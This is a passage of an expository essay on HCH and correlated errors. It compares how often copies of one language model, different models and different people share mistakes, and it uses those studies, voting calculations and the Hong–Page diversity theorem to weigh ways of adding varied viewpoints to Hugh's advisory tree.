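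But the comparison favours people because it defines the correct answer as whatever most of them said. The majority can therefore never be wrong, so a blind spot that most people share never counts as an error. When all nine models disagree with the human majority, Kohli counts nine errors, even if the models have noticed something most people missed. The human figure measures how much people vary in the way they depart from their own consensus. Comparing shared error would require questions whose correct answers don't depend on what most people said.

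Li and colleagues measure how closely a panel of models reproduces the split in people's answers, such as 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for a third, instead of treating one answer as correct. Their 32 models did so about as well as two to four randomly chosen people, depending on the set of questions. The equivalent number of people also depends on the measure. When the researchers compared how varied the errors were, ignoring their size, the same panels matched four to six and a half people.

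Forecasts can be checked against an independent answer once the outcome is known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of an event. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 27% of questions where that seemed likely.

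Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. The method also produces high correlations without any shared bias, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. For example, two people who know nothing might forecast about 50% for events that happen half the time. If each typically strays from 50% by 20 points, independently of the other, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. The three models clearly gave Spiro little more than one model would have, but part of the 0.77 comes from outcomes that surprised every forecaster.

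Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Metaculus users had been too confident or too doubtful on largely the same subjects where the models later erred. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. The evidence is weak because the pattern rests on only five categories of question, but it suggests that a person may miss some errors when checking a model, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same books.

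### Questions that every model gets wrong

How often a whole panel fails together cannot be calculated from the average correlation between pairs, as the three-voter examples showed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the joint failure rate directly for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 gave wrong answers to the same 17 (5.2%) of the 330 mathematics problems that every model attempted.

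Neither a vote nor a router, a program that picks one model for each question, can succeed on those 17 problems. Any method that always outputs one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most one minus the joint failure rate, or 94.8% here. The best single model scored 83.6%, so choosing better among the models' answers could in principle add up to 11.2 percentage points. On a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen tried four routers, and none recovered more than a tenth of the possible gain. The wording of a question contained very little information about which model would get it right.

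Chen also predicted the joint failure rate from the correlations between pairs. A standard statistical model gave 2.1%, less than half the observed rate. The gap grew with the size of the panel, as one would expect if every model gets the same small share of questions wrong. Adding models reduces accidental joint failures but not failures on those questions. The observed rate is based on only 17 joint failures, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 8%. A few of the 17 may also reflect errors in the answer key, which would look exactly like errors shared by every model.

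Offering answer options had a surprisingly large effect on how often all the models failed together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. There was no question that every model got wrong when options were given, but there were 10 when they weren't. Much of this difference must be luck. If 50 models guess at random among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right, although nobody could tell which. Joint failure rates from multiple-choice tests therefore make a panel look safer than it would be on a question like Hugh's, where nobody supplies a list containing the right answer. Five language models graded the answers given without options, so shared errors among the graders could have affected the result.

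The same paper reports one of the few direct comparisons between copies of one model and different models. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among samples from the best model and an average correlation of 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. A vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples of the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. On another test, where the different models were more alike, the advantage fell to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

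Matching the models for accuracy was essential. When Chen formed every possible trio from the 15 models, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member on the harder questions, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar for numerical estimates. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of those same models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried significantly beat a team of copies of the best model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested letting a second model overrule the vote of the first model's copies. This could help a weaker model, but the comparisons did not show that it was better than using the more accurate model alone.

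### When two models accept the same false claim

These results have a simple explanation, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out in a formula. They consider two models that judge the same claims, and ask how often both accept one that is false. They call this false agreement. It is the dangerous case for anyone who relies on disagreement as a warning, because neither model objects. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the first and second model accept, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. Then

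false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the amount correlation adds. The total cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two models cannot both accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts alone.

Suppose a model accepts 20% of false claims, and so does the model that checks it. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.80, as for Chen's copies, this rises to 16.8%, so the check catches few of the first model's errors. The figure is 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% with 0.26.

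Gorbett and colleagues measured the last two correlations in 15 freely downloadable models from five families, where a family is a series of related models from one developer. The figures describe the models' internal activity, not their written answers. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether a claim is true. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet false agreement fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second kind of probe, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

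Part of the reason was that the sample happened to include two families with only one model each, both less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left those two models out, mixed pairs did about one point better with the first kind of probe and no better with the second. The main reason, as the formula shows, is that correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, so reducing it by a quarter could not help much.

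A more accurate checker can reduce false agreement as much as one from a different model family. In the example above, switching to a different family reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. A checker from the same family that accepts 15% of false claims instead of 20% would reduce it to 8.1%, while one from a different family that accepts 25% would reduce it only to 9.5%. False agreement also varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between same-family and different-family pairs.

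Using probes to read the inside of a model didn't make errors more independent either. The probes had less false agreement than the written answers, 9% compared with 13%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for a way to detect false agreement without an answer key. They gave the models each claim along with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they must share an error.

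After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, checking for contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' written answers on three of their sets of claims. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one. A copy of Hugh who has forgotten the water pipes would do the same. He would say yes when asked whether the tram line will cost less than 900 million, and no when asked whether it will cost 900 million or more. His answers are wrong but consistent, which is why checking for contradictions catches careless advisers more easily than mistaken ones.

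### From copies of a model to copies of a person

The table lists each experiment's error correlations and the models it tested. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the tasks and methods differ too much between rows. The human figures have the weaknesses described above.

| Study | Models tested | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 small and medium open models | 0.91 | 0.59 | – |
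| Chen | Six models of similar accuracy, from a mid-2026 pool | 0.80 | 0.42 | – |
| Kohli | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and six others | – | 0.33–0.39 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open models, the oldest from the GPT-J family | – | 0.36 in one family, 0.26 across families | – |

In both studies that included copies of one model, the copies shared more error than different models did. Different models seem to share more error than different people do, although the evidence for this is weaker. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for the bus operator, who learned her trade in another city. Most large models learned from much the same public text, and their developers then trained them in similar ways.

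A model's copies are also an imperfect stand-in for Hugh's. They differ only through the random sampling of tokens, and a developer can lower the temperature until they hardly differ at all, whereas nobody can control how much Hugh's copies vary. If people naturally vary more than models, as the Leuven figures may indicate, his copies would catch more of each other's mistakes than these experiments suggest.

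Models also make some errors that a person would not. The model in the Towers of Hanoi run had trouble with a few arrangements that were no harder than the rest. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the request might avoid such failures, since they seem to depend on the exact text. Hugh, by contrast, would neglect the pipes however the request was worded.

Most of these experiments also used short questions that a model answers in one go. Hugh's copies would have an hour or a day each, could look things up, and would spend much of their time deciding what to ask. None of the experiments measured how often two copies of a model split a large problem the same way and leave out the same part.

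The newest models in the table date from the first half of 2026. Later models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but correlation is no less important for them. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim about two and a half times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each accepts 2%, the same correlation makes this about nineteen times as common. They then both accept only 0.75% of false claims, but a more independent checker would have caught nearly all of those errors.

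## Ways of putting different viewpoints back into the tree

A checker whose mistakes differ from Hugh's would catch errors that his copies miss, so he might want to fill the tree with engineers, economists and bus operators. But he would lose the shared goal that copies of one person have, because a committee of strangers usually doesn't have one.

### What copies have that a committee lacks

Much of what goes wrong in a large bureaucracy comes from people pursuing their own interests. A department head asks for more staff than the work needs, a contractor pads an estimate, or a manager blames another office for a mistake. Economic theories of why large firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, also start from participants who want different things, and most of the inefficiency in those theories disappears if everyone has the same aims. Critics of HCH often compare the tree with a bureaucracy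 and expect it to fail in the same ways, but Hugh's copies have no contracts to win or rivals to blame. They also draw no salaries, so the tree can have far more coordinators than an office could pay for.

The critics answer that well-meaning people still struggle to work together. At a start-up of twenty people who all want it to succeed, it can be hard to tell which task is most urgent or whose mistake caused a failure. Early in the Covid pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. The members already trusted one another to be honest, but they needed the charge because none of them knew how bad a given risk would be for the others. Copies would need something similar,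 since a copy estimating the price of stations cannot tell whether Hugh would gain more from another hour on its estimate or an hour on the track.

Shared aims do not stop a bad argument from spreading either. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and send back an alarming claim that it thinks Hugh urgently needs to hear. Each copy above decides whether to pass the claim on. In a large enough tree, the claims that reach the top will be those that Hugh finds hardest to ignore, true or not. In a mixed group, a claim would have to convince several kinds of people, not just Hugh, to get that far.

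Copies have another advantage when the task is to compare things. Suppose Hugh has twelve possible routes and sends a different adviser to score each one out of 100. If the advisers are strangers, some will mark more harshly than others. If this typically moves a score by 10 points, the difference between two routes' scores will typically be off by about 14 points (10 × √2) from this cause alone, and a poor route with a lenient marker can easily win. Copies are all equally harsh, so this error vanishes. Hugh therefore has good reason to split a survey among copies, even if he wants someone else to check the result.

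### Which shared errors each remedy removes

Putting different people at different nodes removes the most shared error, because they bring their own memories, training and habits. But the benefit depends on which nodes they get. If the engineer prices the track and the economist prices the vehicles, nobody checks anyone else's work, and the water pipes will still be missing if one of Hugh's copies wrote the list of items to price. The engineer would help more by splitting up the construction question herself before she sees the copy's list.

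A second person could add a different viewpoint by redoing only the splits in the top three levels of the tree, where an omission usually loses more than it would near the bottom. In a tree with ten levels and ten questions per copy, those three levels contain only 111 of the 1.1 billion nodes.

Strangers bring back the conflicts of interest, however. The engineer may hope to build the line, and the bus operator may prefer buses. Hugh would also lose part of the original purpose of HCH, which was to work out one person's considered judgment. He could reduce these problems by asking strangers what lies under the street and asking copies how much disruption a better service would justify. He should also collect the strangers' answers before they meet, because people in a group can feel pressure to agree. Wright describes this pressure in the expert committees that Norway and Sweden appoint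 to advise on legislation. Their reports often present a consensus, because governments and the public take a united committee more seriously.

Hugh could instead send his copies to learn different things. One might spend a year with a firm of civil engineers while another reads the accounts of finished tram projects. This removes errors from shared evidence and from gaps in his education, but it does less to correct errors in how he weighs evidence. If he is too easily impressed by confident people, the copy at the engineering firm will give too much weight to what confident engineers tell him.

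The copies should not choose their own courses, because Hugh would pick subjects he already thinks are important. A professional syllabus would include some he would never have picked. The main drawback is the time this takes. A developer who wants to train an AI model on Hugh's work can collect many examples of what he does in ten minutes, but very few of what he does in ten years. A copy that has spent years among engineers may also come to care more about elegant bridges than Hugh does, so the copies' aims may drift apart along with their viewpoints.

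Assigning roles is much quicker. Hugh can tell one copy that the estimate is at least 200 million too low and ask it to explain why. This gives the copy a reason to think about the ground under the street, which it wouldn't have if he asked it to confirm the prices. People who answered again after assuming their first answer was wrong gained a little accuracy, but less than they would have by asking someone else. A role can make Hugh search for longer and in a different direction, so it helps with things he knows but didn't think of, but it can't supply facts he never learned.

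Critics with a duty to object also raise false alarms. If a critic objects to 90% of bad estimates and 60% of good ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Hugh would do better to ignore the fact that the critic objected and judge the objection itself, but he has to do that with the same mind that produced the estimate.

He could also require his copies to use different methods. One could price a list of parts, another could compare past projects, and another could work through the construction month by month. This removes mistakes that a particular method causes. As Littlewood and Miller showed, two methods with opposite weaknesses can even fail together less often than independent ones would. But a false belief that enters every method, such as a wrong steel price, survives. Hugh will also be worse at using some of the methods, which makes his answers less accurate. To benefit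 from the variety, he has to decide in advance what to do when the methods disagree, for example to look for the cause of any gap of more than 10%. Otherwise he is likely to explain the gap away.

The last remedy is for a copy to work out how another expert would reason. It might read the bus operator's reports on earlier projects and then write the estimate she would give. This can help when Hugh knows how she thinks but doesn't normally think that way himself. He can test the method by asking copies to reconstruct her estimates for finished projects and comparing them with her actual estimates.

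But Hugh needs her most where he cannot predict her answer. If a copy could always reconstruct it, she would add nothing to what the tree already contains. If she once hit an unmapped water main and never wrote about it, the reconstruction will leave it out. Hugh may also mistake the reconstruction for a second opinion, even though it omits whatever he doesn't know about her.

### Nine consultations, shared out in three ways

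To see how much different people could add, suppose Hugh can consult nine advisers on each yes-or-no question. They can be nine copies of himself, three copies each of three people, or nine different people. As before, Hugh is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, his blind spot, which makes him right 80% of the time overall. Everyone is as accurate as Hugh and has a blind spot of the same size. Assume for now that different people's blind spots are independent.

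The majority of nine copies of Hugh is right 80.4% of the time. With three people, each person's three copies vote first, and that vote is right 81.5% of the time. The three results then go to a second vote, which is right with probability

0.815³ + 3 × 0.815² × 0.185 = 0.910

Nine different people are right 98.0% of the time. (If Hugh has three copies each of three people and counts all nine votes at once, the figure is 91.9%, slightly better than voting in two rounds. A person whose copies split two to one then has less influence than one whose copies all agree.)

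In practice, people's blind spots overlap. The table shows how often the majority is right when part of each person's blind spot is common to everyone and the rest is independent from person to person.

| Share of each blind spot that everyone has in common | Nine copies of one person | Three copies each of three people | Nine different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| A quarter | 80.4% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
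| Half | 80.4% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 80.6% | 80.4% |

If everyone shares half of their blind spot, the advantage of nine people over nine copies falls from nearly 18 percentage points to less than 10. A tenth of all questions are then in everybody's blind spot, and almost all of the panel's remaining errors are on those questions, so adding more people of the same sort would hardly help. Most of the gain comes from the first two newcomers, who raise the panel's accuracy from 80.4% to 87.5%. The next six add only 2.4 points.

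If somebody knows what is in Hugh's blind spot, teaching him is simpler than bringing in different people. Suppose a course removed half of the blind spot, so that he was right 95% of the time on those questions too. Nine copies of the better-informed Hugh would be right 90.2% of the time, about as often as nine different people who share half their blind spots. Different people are most useful for mistakes that nobody has identified yet.

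### Experiments with different people in the tree

Ought (2020) tried something like this with real people. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them, using only claims they were at least 90% sure about. For every claim, including the false ones, the expert built a small tree of supporting evidence out of sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine it. At least four participants then judged each step of the argument without seeing the other steps. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

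Without any evidence, participants did no better than chance. With the larger trees, the best rule for combining their judgments passed 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. That rule nearly gave every judge a veto, since a single very low score could make a step fail. A rule based on the median judge, with a stricter pass mark, passed 6 true claims and 4 false ones. Ought found the better rule by trying many on the same data, so it would probably do less well on new claims. Still, the comparison suggests that if the main worry is passing false claims, the most doubtful member of a varied group may be a better guide than the typical one.

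Although the judges often disagreed, they still overlooked the same sort of thing. Nine false claims passed under a third, more moderate rule, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that the evidence for part of the claim was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. According to the evidence, the reviewer was glad the film had spread, but because of its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and could not use a quotation to show that something was absent. Hugh's critics would have the same trouble with the pipes if he let them comment only on the items in his list.

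Since different people judged the steps, the experiment doesn't test copies. Neither does a relay that researchers ran in late 2018, in which people passed a programming problem to someone new every ten minutes. The teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A newcomer could spend the whole ten minutes reading the notes. One participant compared this to returning to his own work after a long break, so fresh copies of one person would presumably lose time this way too.

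### The claim that diversity beats ability

The best-known formal argument for mixed groups is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability". In the theorem, a group searches for the best solution to a problem. Each member improves the current solution as far as they can, then hands it to the next, and the group stops when nobody can improve it further.

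A small example shows how a group of weaker members can win. Suppose there are four transit plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the search is equally likely to start from any of them.

| Member | From plan 1 | From plan 2 | From plan 3 | From plan 4 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Reaches 4 | Reaches 4 | Stuck at 3 | Stays at 4 | 3.75 |
| Ben | Reaches 2 | Stuck at 2 | Reaches 4 | Stays at 4 | 3.00 |
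| Carol | Reaches 3 | Reaches 3 | Stuck at 3 | Stays at 4 | 3.25 |

Anna is the best of the three on her own. But a second Anna gets stuck wherever the first does, so any number of Annas average 3.75. Ben and Carol together always reach plan 4. From plan 1, for example, Ben gets to plan 2, Carol gets from there to plan 3, and Ben then gets to plan 4.

Hong and Page's theorem has four main conditions. Every member can tell which of two solutions is better, and they all agree. No member always finds the best solution alone. For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool of possible members can improve it. One type of member is better on average than all the others. Hong and Page then draw a large population at random from the pool and compare a random group from that population with a group of the same size containing its best individuals. They prove that the random group does better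 if the groups and the population are large enough.

The proof works because a large enough population contains many people of the single best type. The group of the best individuals therefore consists entirely of copies of one person, who sometimes gets stuck. In a large random group, whenever one member gets stuck, another can almost certainly take the next step.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation with less extreme groups. They gave each of 2,000 points on a circle a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths and moved forward by one of them whenever this led to a higher value. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers reached about 94.5 on average, compared with about 92.6 for teams of the ten best. The best solvers used similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

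In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has almost no content. Its conditions ensure that copies of the best member get stuck and that a sufficiently varied group does not, so the conclusion merely restates them. She also pointed out that the published theorem needs a further condition, that no two solutions have the same value. She thought that the random teams in the simulation succeeded because of their randomness, a standard aid in computer searches, and that this had little to do with diversity as people usually mean it. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that randomness helps in this model because it produces teams with a variety of step lengths, so diversity does explain the result.

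Thompson's objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the theorem to choose a committee, because people choosing a committee don't choose between a mixed group and a set of clones. Hugh does face that choice, so the comparison in the proof is relevant to him. It shows that if copies of him get stuck somewhere, adding more copies won't help, but adding other people will if at least one of them can see the next step. The theorem assumes that such a person exists, though. If every engineer in the pool forgets the water pipes, a random group of engineers will get stuck too.

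Another criticism is that neighbouring points in the simulation have unrelated values, so a solver who does well on one circle has little advantage on the next. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues tried smoother problems, where nearby solutions have similar values, and found that groups of the best solvers could then beat random groups. Skill in one such problem carries over to others, so it is much more like real expertise. Estimating the cost of a tram line is probably closer to this case, since an engineer who has priced ten lines accurately should do better than most people on the eleventh.

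Hugh also struggles to meet the condition that everyone can recognise a better solution. In the model, Ben never has to persuade Carol that plan 4 is worth more than plan 3. But when the bus operator says 1,050 million and Hugh's total is 800 million, Hugh can't look up which figure is more accurate. Copies are well suited to the condition about shared aims, though. A group with Hugh's aims and other people's knowledge would be close to ideal, and training his copies differently is an attempt to create one.

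### What variety costs in accuracy

Hugh may have to accept less accurate advisers to get different ones. Suppose he replaces two of three copies with strangers whose errors are independent of his and of each other's. If each stranger is right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 74.4% of the time, worse than Hugh alone. Each stranger has to be right at least two-thirds of the time for the group to match Hugh alone, and about 69% of the time for it to do better than the three copies did.

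The requirement is looser for a larger panel. If nine people are each right only 65% of the time, their majority is right 82.8% of the time, which is slightly better than nine copies of Hugh, even though each person is less accurate than he is. This result depends on the nine being truly independent.

Turkmen and colleagues compared three ways to choose a panel of language models for medical exam questions. Twelve models labeled a proposed answer to each question as correct or incorrect. The most obvious way is to take the most accurate models, which Turkmen and colleagues prove is best if errors are independent. A panel of the five most accurate models was wrong 17.0% of the time. Four of the five came from the same company and tended to make the same mistakes.

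Another approach gave more weight to avoiding models that repeated the panel's existing answers. It soon added two models that were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the panel's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. The most successful approach added whichever model gave the most information about the correct answer beyond the panel's existing answers. It chose fairly accurate models from several companies, and its five-model panel was wrong 16.3% of the time.

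These differences are small. The best single model was wrong only about 17% of the time, so even the best panel improved on it by less than a percentage point. The method also estimated each model's tendencies from more than 6,000 questions with known answers. Hugh has no such record of his advisers, so he would have to guess how much each one adds.

Combining several answers from one good model can work better than mixing in answers from weaker models. Wenzhe Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, studied systems in which several models each write an answer and another model merges them. Using repeated answers from the single best model instead improved results by 6.6 percentage points on a test of general instruction following, and by a smaller amount on average across tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Mixing models had lowered the average quality of the answers,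 and the merged result depended more on that quality than on the answers' variety.

This is compatible with Chen's result that three different models beat three samples of the best one, because Chen's models were about equally accurate. Merging answers may also benefit more than voting from small differences between copies, because a model that reads nine answers can use a good idea that appears in only one of them.

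If accuracy is equal, variety seems to help, provided that it's the right kind. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write when they answer open-ended chat prompts. They used file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

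(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is small if one text helps to compress the other, which happens when they have similar structure. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters of each text, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could explain. The remainder reflects how the two models arrange what they write. Pairs of models that differed more here gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, though the relationship was modest. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict fewer shared mistakes once Tieman and Markou accounted for structure and accuracy.

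They then looked at all 501,942 possible panels of five and selected the 200 most varied for each set of questions. With a majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from less carefully chosen panels of equally accurate models. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

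The benefit depended on the voting rule. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the varied panels answered fewer questions and were right about as often when they did answer. Tieman and Markou think the gains were modest partly because the models, which came from 20 providers, did not differ much to begin with. Human advisers may offer more variety, but nobody has tested whether the way two people write predicts how often they make the same mistake. The method would suit Hugh in one respect, since it requires no questions with known answers.

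### The person at the root

However Hugh fills the tree, he still decides whom to ask and how to judge their replies, so he faces a version of Goldman's novice problem. Suppose he consults nine different people whose majority is right 98% of the time, but overrules the majority half the time it disagrees with him, whether or not it is right. His accuracy then falls to 89%, halfway between the majority's and his own. In practice he would probably do worse, because he will be certain that the majority is wrong on some of the questions in his blind spot.

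He could commit in advance to accepting the majority's answer. This would stop him from overruling good advice, but only on questions he has thought to ask and can put to a vote. If he asks nine engineers whether the listed works will cost less than 900 million, they may all correctly say yes. He would also need to let them add to the list and take their additions seriously.

Hugh's blind spots can also affect which advisers he chooses. If he picks people whose work impresses him, he will tend to pick those who think as he does. He could instead draw names at random from a professional register, or ask each adviser who else to consult. The engineer might refer him to the water company, which he would not have thought of. But each register covers only one profession, so Hugh still has to choose which registers to use, and his blind spots can affect that choice too.

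Some questions at the top of the tree have no expert who could outvote Hugh. For example, how much disruption a faster journey is worth depends on what he values, and HCH is supposed to work out his own answer. If he has forgotten the shopkeepers who will lose customers while the street is closed, an adviser can remind him, but he has to decide how much their losses count.
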